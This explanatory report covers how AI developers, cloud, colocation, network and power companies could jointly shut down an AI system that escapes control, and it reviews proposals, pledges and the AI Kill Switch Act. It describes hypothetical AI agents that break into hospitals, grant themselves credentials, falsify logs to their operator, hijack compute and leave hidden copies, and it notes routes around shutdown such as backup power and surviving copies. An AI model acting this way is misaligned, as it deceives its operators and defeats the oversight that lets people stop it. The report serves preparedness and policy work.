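# Pre-agreed triggers and joint shutdown protocols among AI infrastructure providers

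## Who can switch an AI system off, and what acting together would require

A joint shutdown protocol is an advance agreement among companies on how they would together restrict or stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It would settle what counts as an emergency, who declares one and what each company then does. The parties would be the developer that trained the AI model and the infrastructure providers that supply the computing, data center space, network connections and electricity it runs on. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that talk of an AI "kill switch" spread in September 2026, two months after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

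The emergency is usually called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic consequences. This definition excludes ordinary software faults and crimes that people commit using AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, keeps these cases separate because misuse and ordinary failure both have an owner whom someone can order to act. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the stricter wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Companies that signed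 a protocol with the stricter wording would have no obligation under it to act against an escaped agent that one technician could still unplug.

### What a running AI depends on

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer normally keeps the weights to itself, but it may license them to another firm or publish them. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

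A model's weights must be loaded onto specialized chips to run, and the chips need a data center to house and cool them. The developer sometimes owns both the chips and the data center, but often it rents computing from a cloud company. The chips may also be in a colocation center, whose operator leases space, cooling and power to many tenants who run their own machines. Network carriers link the data center to the internet. A utility supplies electricity over a grid that may have a separate operator, and most large data centers also have their own generators and batteries.

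The remaining, less visible dependency is credentials: the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) into other systems. Each system's operator can revoke the agent's credentials for that system, but only if the operator knows which ones the agent holds.

Gruetzemacher gives a similar list of "survival dependencies" that adds hardware factories and autonomous robots to data centers, networks and power. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need all five to function at global scale but could survive locally with only some of them. Factories and robots matter for a system trying to sustain itself over years, so a protocol for the first hours of an emergency would mostly concern the other three, plus credentials.

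Stopping an AI is easy when one company holds everything it runs on. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought local measures could have been enough for the incidents up to September 2026, but called a global shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". The difficulty grows with the number of machines and owners. The most capable systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could host an escaped system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the few giant sites that could have produced it.

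### Six rungs, with a different hand on each

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, from watching the system to cutting the building off from the grid. They put the grid cutoff last because it is the least precise and most costly measure.

| Rung | Action | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider |
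| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data center operator |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government |

The deployer on the first rung is the company that puts the model to use, which may not be the one that trained it. Transit providers on the fifth are carriers that pass traffic between networks, and internet exchanges are the places where networks connect. The developer appears only on the first three rungs. From the fourth rung up, every switch belongs to a company that probably knows little about AI models and may never have dealt with the developer. Each rung can also fail in its own way, most obviously the sixth, where backup generators could keep the system running.

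The table lists network disconnection as "voluntary" on the second rung and "compelled" on the fifth because carriers and exchanges have not yet promised to cut anyone off for this reason. If an advance agreement included them, part of the fifth rung would become voluntary. This change is much of what a joint protocol could add to the existing ladder.

A higher rung on the ladder does not necessarily mean a harsher measure. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 piece from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji divide the technology into intervention levels, from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organizations with technical control of the switch, and offers both narrow and broad actions. On the network, an owner can temporarily block one internet address or cut the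 links among many. In the data center, an owner can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Credential controls have a similar range. Axios describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account.

Disconnecting one chip, a measure at the physical end of the scale, may do far less damage than suspending a large customer's account, even though the suspension looks like an administrative step. A protocol would therefore have to state how much to switch off, which matters most, as well as which rung to use.

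How much infrastructure owners need to coordinate depends on the incident. Misuse of a commercial AI service is fairly contained, and Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the service may deal with it. An agent that has left its test environment without the deployer noticing may require several broader measures at once, and so more coordination. Gruetzemacher sorts measures against a hostile AI by severity instead of by owner. The mildest class includes closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. The middle class includes splitting or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the most severe class, authorities shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage because the alternative is worse. These classes outline a graduated response, but most of the companies that own the infrastructure have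 no part in writing it.

### One model, three companies

Colgan and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why ownership matters. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship and starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees, while sending the firm falsified logs.

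The developer knows the underlying model best, but its license covers only what the firm may build and sell. The license gives the developer no operational control over the altered agent or the machines it runs on. If the firm had used the model through the developer's own servers, the developer could have cut off the firm's access. The deploying firm has the controls, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong, and it has no full inventory of the credentials. Hospitals and utilities can see that someone is inside their systems, but they may not know that the intruder is an AI or where it runs.

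The remaining option is the colocation operator, which could stop every copy of the agent in the building by cutting the power or the network cable to the firm's machines. But the operator does not normally see what its tenants compute, so it would know only that a stranger had accused a customer whose bills were paid.

In this case, one company, the colocation operator, could switch the agent off. But the companies that have the evidence lack a way to get it to the operator, and the operator lacks a reason to act on their word. If the agent has also put copies of itself on computers in some of the organizations it entered, action by the operator alone would not be enough. Several companies would then have to act at nearly the same time, since any copy left running could restore the others.

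### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Companies can respond to such a case together in looser or tighter ways, but in public discussion people tend to use words like "coordination" without distinguishing between them.

The loosest form of joint action is sharing warnings. The developer hears of the break-ins and tells other companies what to look for, but none of them has to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, stresses this limit in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The paper distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal reporting of an incident to an authority, and both from incident response, the real-time work of containing the damage. It notes that a body that can receive reports does not necessarily have the capacity to act on them.

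Companies may also act separately at the same time, each on its own plan. According to Axios, OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure sets a trigger and a deadline, but only for OpenAI. It would not stop the agent in the colocation case, because that agent does not run on the developer's machines. Even if the data center, the carriers and the victims all happened to act on the same afternoon, none of them could have counted on the others beforehand or known in what order to act.

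Joint action under an advance agreement differs in that the companies have made promises to one another. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone issuing a shutdown order has to find out, including the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. A joint protocol would answer as much of this as possible before the event. The colocation operator would know whose declaration to trust, how to verify the message, and which machines to cut off first. The protocol would also need a rule for switching the machines back on. Gruetzemacher argues that companies should not relax containment until someone has removed the threat, because otherwise they would face the same threat again, possibly with dormant copies on other devices.

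The first clause of a joint shutdown protocol, which defines the trigger, may be the hardest to write. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and that AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate.

A government order is a different arrangement because it doesn't require the company's consent. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). Bills before Congress would create powers aimed specifically at AI, and California has appointed experts to help develop a "kill switch" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Companies could combine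 an order with a protocol by agreeing in advance that a public official makes the declaration and rehearsing their response.

### What exists in December 2026

No cloud, data center or power companies are publicly known to have signed a joint AI shutdown agreement, though a confidential one could exist.

The closest thing AI companies have to a joint shutdown protocol is a March 2025 agreement between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which covers only information sharing. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange material on vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. They may use what they learn to improve their incident response plans. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions that members have shared collections of jailbreaks (tricks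 that get a model past its safeguards) and plan a trial with AI companies outside the Forum. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run large cloud businesses, so some infrastructure providers already take part, although they joined as developers. In the Forum's description of incident response, the affected developer leads, possibly with help from lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but the description does not list data center operators, carriers or utilities.

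On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. All four operate inside a single company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could one day lead to shared measures, but the accord is voluntary and Mascellino mentions no joint shutdown.

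The US government has brought together roughly the right mix of companies, but to fix software vulnerabilities. In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities and helps to get them patched. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a group of leading AI developers and providers of essential services who share what they find and coordinate their responses. The White House also ordered a separate information-sharing center for AI security in 2025, but it was still the subject of "ongoing policy dialogue" in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

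Private cybersecurity efforts after the July break-in have a similar scope. More than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Cisco and Dell, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build defensive tools that security teams can inspect and run themselves (Teknisk Ukeblad, *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk dataangrep*). In an August letter, more than 100 companies called for collective action to use AI to protect critical public services (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*).

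Companies' advance promises about electricity most closely resemble a shutdown protocol. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) in March 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The pledge commits them to coordinate with grid operators and, where possible, make their backup generation available when power is scarce. Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI started a coalition for flexible data center power in September (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). OpenAI went further in November, promising to reduce electricity use at the US campuses it develops itself whenever extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). In all of these, the trigger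 is a shortage of electricity, and a data center that switches to its own generators can keep all its models running.

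## The case for agreeing on triggers and roles in advance

The colocation operator in the Brown University case could have stopped the agent within minutes, but it had no reason to trust the companies that held the evidence. Supporters of advance agreement want companies to build that trust beforehand by settling which evidence counts and what each company must do when it arrives. They argue that a crisis leaves no time to negotiate, that no company wants to face the consequences of acting alone, and that people in an emergency tend to argue about whether the situation is serious enough to count as an emergency.

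### No time to negotiate

Automated systems can do damage faster than people can organise a response. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. An AI that copies itself could do damage just as quickly. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but not yet spread, so it still depends on computers that people can identify. During this window, one company might end the incident by disconnecting a few machines. Afterwards, many companies would have to act, and any hours they spent working out who may instruct whom would make the job bigger.

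Many of the questions that cause delay have nothing to do with AI. The operator's lawyers would ask whether cutting off a paying tenant breaches the lease, what evidence would protect the company in court, and who pays if the accusation is wrong. The operator could get good answers in a month, but not in the middle of the night from a developer it has never dealt with. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to settle such matters in their customer contracts, so that customers have already accepted that the developer may restrict the model. They also want exceptions in contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, because a developer could otherwise be under pressure to restart a dangerous model to meet the guarantee. A colocation lease could contain similar clauses.

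The London policy institute Chatham House applies the argument to governments, which it says "should not negotiate from scratch" in a crisis. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that fix the scope and main obligations beforehand but include parts that governments can adapt to the event. Its precedents include the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbon gases. A US-led draft was ready years before enough governments wanted to adopt it.

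The Kigali example only partly supports the case for a shutdown protocol. The draft saved time once governments were willing, but nobody had to act on it within hours, as a shutdown protocol would require. Chatham House accepts that using any prepared text will still depend on political will at the moment of crisis. Companies that want to be sure of a fast response would therefore have to sign commitments in advance, because an unsigned draft would not bind them.

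### The cost of acting alone

Shutting down a system hurts a company immediately. O'Brien and colleagues list lost revenue, legal claims, a damaged reputation and customers who move to a competitor. That competitor may gain by being less careful. Developers who expect this may set the threshold for a shutdown too high, or never build the tools for one.

Infrastructure providers also face the problem that one company's shutdown may achieve nothing. Suppose that copies of an escaped agent are running at five hosting companies, and any surviving copy can restore the others. Shutting down the affected machines costs each company $10 million. If all five act, each avoids $50 million in damage, but if one holds back, none of them avoids any. A company that considers only its own finances will act if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance (10/50) that the other four will all act.

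Suppose a company considers each of the four others 60% likely to shut down, independently of the rest. The chance that all four do so is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so it leaves its machines running, and the others reason in the same way. If a signed agreement raises its confidence in each of them to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95⁴, or about 81%, and shutting down is easily worth the money. With only two companies, 60% confidence would have been enough. These figures are invented, but the need for assurance does grow with the number of owners, and an escaped AI could be running on machines that belong to many.

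In this example nobody gains by breaking the agreement, so a credible promise is enough. Competition between developers is harder to deal with, because a developer that keeps its model running while the others stop can take their customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest penalties for developers that fail to withdraw a dangerous model, and a mutual insurance fund like the protection and indemnity clubs in shipping. The fund would repay part of the loss to any member that had to withdraw a model. Hosting companies could also use such a fund, especially to compensate tenants they cut off by mistake.

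### A rule in place of an argument

Senior officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis during exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members while criminals in the scenario used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In a second round, an equally capable model with openly available weights and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

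Without clear triggers, participants "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it", and international negotiations were too slow to help. The officials named pre-agreed thresholds as a priority. However, the scenario was about criminal misuse, the players were ministers rather than companies, and the sessions did not compare groups with and without thresholds. The exercises are good evidence that people hesitate, but only weak evidence that a written threshold would prevent this.

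Companies might hesitate even more, because each would have money at stake. The ministers had a similar conflict of interest because their government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. A cloud company would face much the same conflict if the suspect system belonged to its largest customer. Companies can agree on a fair threshold more easily while nobody knows whose customer will cross it.

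A rule is most valuable when people can see a danger but have not yet confirmed any harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that escalating at this stage is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the danger and its effects. The colocation case clearly meets the last condition, since the developer understood the model, the hospitals saw the intruder and the operator saw neither.

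Gomez and colleagues take their precedent from public health. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Countries accepted this duty in advance, so an official who finds one case does not have to argue that it is serious enough to report. The duty is only to notify, though, which is far less burdensome than disconnecting a customer. Companies would probably accept an automatic duty to warn each other much more readily than one to switch something off.

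### What the main proposals recommend

The RAND study by Somani and colleagues focuses mostly on preparation. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider requiring developers to report incidents, and should protect employees who disclose risks. These steps would improve the evidence available at the start of an emergency, but they do not specify how a data center operator should act on it.

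Chatham House comes closer to joint action, recommending that companies work with governments and one another on "synchronized responses" tied to pre-agreed red lines, including shutting down models. Governments would have emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, within limits set by the courts. Chatham House also recommends emergency communication channels along the whole AI supply chain, and names energy, mining and telecommunications companies as possible participants. These companies would share information, but Chatham House does not say which of them should disconnect what.

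Gruetzemacher argues that whether a prearranged response should be automatic depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental loss of control, several AI systems might set each other off faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so a circuit breaker can trip automatically and reset quickly. But an adversarial AI adapts to what its opponents do, so people must escalate deliberately, with approval from a higher level at each step and no quick reset.

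The two responses also differ in political difficulty. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install circuit breakers now, like those already used in financial markets and power grids. Preparing for deliberate escalation, in Gruetzemacher's view, would require the kind of authorization governments use for national security. If so, companies could agree on an automatic response to accidents without waiting for a new law.

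In the first hour, nobody may know which kind of incident it is. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognizing the difference is important, but leaves detection and verification out of the framework. A protocol could partly avoid the problem by starting with isolation that causes little disruption and can be reversed, which helps in both cases, and keeping it in place until investigators know the cause. This would sacrifice the quick reset that makes circuit breakers attractive.

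Gruetzemacher also proposes that authorities use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. By this standard, a company could isolate one tenant on fairly modest evidence. Shutting down a region's power would require near certainty and the highest political approval. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for regional power shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm.

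*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023), an older proposal, gives more detail about what happens inside a company. It is written for developers whose customers use a model through the developer's own interface, and its method doesn't work for models with published weights. It describes five kinds of correction: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Developers would apply these in a four-stage process borrowed from cybersecurity, with stages for preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery.

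One hypothetical case shows what preparation can achieve. A language model called Model D hijacks customers' requests to other copies of itself to gain computing power, and between 1 and 2 a.m. about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the question. An automatic limit suspends service to all but essential customers once unsatisfactory answers exceed 3%. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the team leader's playbook allows an emergency shutdown without their approval. The team orders one and alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply the computing power.

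The arrangement works only within the company. Model D's developer starts urging its competitors to keep comparable models off the internet only after the shutdown, and it can rely only on persuasion. Under a joint protocol, the competitors would already have accepted some duty to respond.

O'Brien and colleagues fill part of this gap in an appendix on cloud companies. They recommend that developers, regulators and compute providers write a shared playbook. For each type of incident, it would set out what each party knows, what it can do, what it is responsible for, when it must inform the others and how they reach decisions. Of these proposals, the playbook is closest to a joint shutdown protocol, but it does not include network carriers or power suppliers.

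### Agreements to stop building

Other proposals use advance commitments to restrain AI development rather than to stop an escaped system. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme with five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

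Alaga and Schuett described four ways to get developers to pause. Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only sanction, or developers could bind themselves to one another by contract. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model failed the auditor's tests. Finally, the law could require testing and pausing. A shutdown protocol could take any of these forms too. The shared auditor is particularly relevant because it would let someone other than a competitor declare that the trigger had been met.

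Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a related proposal on November 30, 2026, in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the common yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy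 way of saying that there are no limits, since they are "evolving".

Capability limits and emergency protocols address different problems. A limit applies to a model that its developer still controls. The developer complies by not taking the next step, and can take months to consider that step. An emergency protocol applies after control has failed, must work within hours, and depends on companies that have never trained a model. A system well below any agreed limit could still escape and do serious damage. But the two could complement each other, because a model's measured capability could help infrastructure providers decide how urgently to react if it escapes.

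States have their own versions of the idea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for governments to build an "Off Switch" before they agree on whether to use it. This would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and issued an official guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

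Most of these proposals give infrastructure providers little or nothing to do, as the following comparison shows.

| Proposal | Who would act | What starts the response | Part given to infrastructure providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | Developers | A failed capability test | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Developers | Thresholds based on each threat | Cloud companies share a playbook |
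| Somani and colleagues | Governments, developers, safety institutes | Shared criteria, still to be written | No separate duties |
| Chatham House | States, international bodies, companies | Pre-agreed red lines | Share information |
| Barnett and Scher | States | A political decision to halt | No separate duties |
| Gruetzemacher | Operators and public authorities | The type and severity of the incident | Their equipment is the main target |
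| OpenAI | AI labs | A capability threshold | None |

### A composite protocol, step by step

No organization has published or adopted the protocol described here, which combines the proposals above with some additions where they leave gaps. The colocation case can be used to test it. The protocol's members are the developer, cloud and colocation companies, network carriers and power suppliers, who jointly staff a duty desk around the clock.

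The process starts when a hospital's security staff find an intruder that works faster than a person could and report it to the desk. The desk should accept reports from outsiders, because in this case the victims notice the problem before any member does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest watching user complaints, outside researchers' findings and the news as well. A developer's employees may also know of a danger it has not disclosed, so they would need the protected channels that Somani and colleagues recommend.

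The desk then checks who sent the report. Anyone who could forge a report might get a competitor disconnected, and the agent itself could write a convincing email. O'Brien and colleagues call for secure channels and hotlines but do not specify how these should work. The desk could simply call the hospital back on a number it already has. Members could sign their messages to each other cryptographically.

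A genuine report can still be mistaken, so the desk has to verify it. Cybersecurity teams sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and "benign positives", such as an intrusion test that the victim has paid for. That is quite plausible here, because the firm that runs the agent sells cyber operations. The desk asks the hospital whether it ordered a test, compares its evidence with that of other victims and asks the developer whether the behavior looks like its model. It should not rely on the firm's logs, which the agent has falsified. Officials in exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran similarly depended on the developer's account of its own model, and they asked for independent technical capacity. Chatham House would give this role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Verification also needs a deadline, like the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its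 staff, or it will become the debate that the protocol was meant to prevent.

Next, the desk grades the severity. Gomez and colleagues designed a three-grade scheme to help governments decide when an incident needs an international response. "Discard" requires no response, "alert" calls for sharing information or offering support, and "escalate" calls for coordinated action. Stolen weights or a developer's loss of control are automatically graded "escalate", even if nobody has been harmed yet. The scheme also counts incidents with the same cause together, which is important in the colocation case because hundreds of victims may each see a minor break-in.

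Gomez and colleagues applied the scheme to ten incidents and scenarios. It escalated five, graded two as alerts and discarded three. The only loss-of-control case among the ten, which concerned an autonomous agent's strategic misalignment, was graded as an alert. That grade may have been right, but in a joint protocol it would have led to a warning and no shutdown.

The desk now notifies the members whose equipment the agent depends on. The notice should include the grade, the evidence, the machines or addresses involved, the action requested and when everyone should take it. It must go over a channel the agent cannot read. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes hold back a visible response to avoid alerting an intruder, which is a reason to keep the list of recipients short.

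Each member then takes the measures for its own layer, starting with the mildest that could work. The colocation operator disconnects the firm's machines from the network but leaves them powered on to preserve evidence. The hospitals and other victims revoke the credentials the agent was using, and the developer helps them recognize the agent's activity. If copies of the agent turn up elsewhere, cloud companies suspend the affected accounts and carriers block the addresses. These steps would move the response from Gruetzemacher's mildest class, which stays within one data center, to the middle one. Power suppliers remain on standby, since government would have to decide on any wider power cut.

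Exempting essential customers makes a shutdown less harmful, but it can let the AI evade it. In the Model D case, the developer kept the service running for essential users, and about 15% of their requests continued to produce unrelated answers. It would be better for these customers to have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require this by contract.

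If a member doesn't answer the notice because its executives are asleep, the remedy is a duty officer with written authority to act, as in the Model D case. A company that doesn't respond at all is a harder problem, because the other members cannot shut down its machines. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect by default if someone has compromised it, and members could apply the same principle to a silent company. After a set time, carriers would stop passing traffic to and from the machines named in the notice. This default should cover only narrow, reversible measures, since the company may be silent because its communications are under attack rather than because it is negligent.

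Restoring service should require as much care as cutting it off. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until someone has verified that the threat is gone. O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors or testers to be involved and the bar to be very high for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. In the colocation case, investigators would search the victims' networks for hidden copies before the operator reconnects anything. If the alarm proves false, the operator needs authority to reconnect the tenant without waiting for the full procedure.

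The members review every activation, including false alarms. They establish the root cause, ask why nobody caught the problem earlier and share the findings with the rest of the industry. O'Brien and colleagues suggest inviting outsiders, possibly even competitors, to make sure the review is accurate. The members would also settle compensation claims then and adjust the trigger if it fired too easily or too late.

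Drills would have to start before the first emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises for developers, and Chatham House recommends scenario exercises for decision-makers. A joint drill would also have to include the night staff of data centers and carriers, because they would do much of the work. The organizers could send a test notice without warning, leave one member's phone unanswered, and time how long a technician takes to reach the right machines.

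## The case for shutdown by government order

Supporters of government shutdown powers doubt that a company would keep a voluntary promise to disconnect its largest customer in a real emergency. A drill can test how quickly a technician reaches the right machines, but not whether the company would allow the disconnection. Supporters would give the decision to a public official and penalize refusal heavily enough that the company would be better off obeying.

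### Why a private promise may fail

In the earlier example of five hosting companies, each weighed a $10 million shutdown against $50 million in damage, and acted only if it saw more than a 20% chance that the other four would all act too. Suppose the law fines any host that disobeys a shutdown order $F million. If p is the chance that the other four all act, a company expects to gain $(50p − 10) million by obeying and to lose $F million by refusing, so it obeys when p > (10 − F)/50.

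Without a fine, the right-hand side is the original 20%. With any fine above $10 million, it is negative, so the company shuts down even if it expects no other company to.

Companies could write the same penalty into a contract, but they could also refuse to sign, or withdraw when complying became expensive. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) gives two examples of voluntary commitments that companies did not keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and eight of them failed to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

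These examples are stronger evidence against public pledges than against contracts. Nobody could sue a company for ignoring the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's pledge bound only Anthropic. Its stated reason for dropping the pledge, a collective action problem, supports a mutual agreement, which should solve such problems. But no AI company has yet signed a contract of this kind with real penalties, so there is no record of companies honoring one.

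A private agreement also lacks public authority, so the members' duty desk could not force the firm in the colocation case to hand over its logs, or force a host that never joined to do anything. The desk would also depend on its members for money. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Rif Saurous, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. A desk that had to declare an emergency at its largest funder would be under the same pressure.

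US law currently provides few means of shutting down an AI model. A July press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), notes that developers have no legal duty to keep a working means of intervening in their models. When the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models shut down in June, it had to use an export law, which the release calls awkward. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker support for letting an official order a shutdown, which goes further than requiring companies to have the capability.

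### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would give shutdown powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

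The Act would apply to AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover companies that operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. To be covered, a company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Act would exempt purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses. A lawyer named Bhargava told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold.

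The revenue condition could also exempt the newest and most capable models for months. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so it would fall outside the Act if "such technology" means each model separately, but not if it means all of a company's large models together. The Secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions, which the Act would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

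Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep four technical capabilities:

- stopping inference, which means stopping the model from producing answers or actions
- ending users' access
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shutting the system down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a graduated response when there is evidence of a credible risk. The listed measures include slowing the model, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the model, and moving essential operations to a backup or an earlier version. The heading of this part of the bill uses the term "deployment corrections", the title of the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which proposes similar measures. The Secretary would not have to adopt this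 framework, so the final rules might require only the four basic capabilities.

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which includes loss of control as well as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that such an incident has occurred, and order action proportionate to it. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary checks compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and reports to Congress.

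A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. A mistaken order could therefore stay in force for a week before the request is resolved. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. Apart from these appeals, the bill has no procedure for lifting an order once the danger is over.

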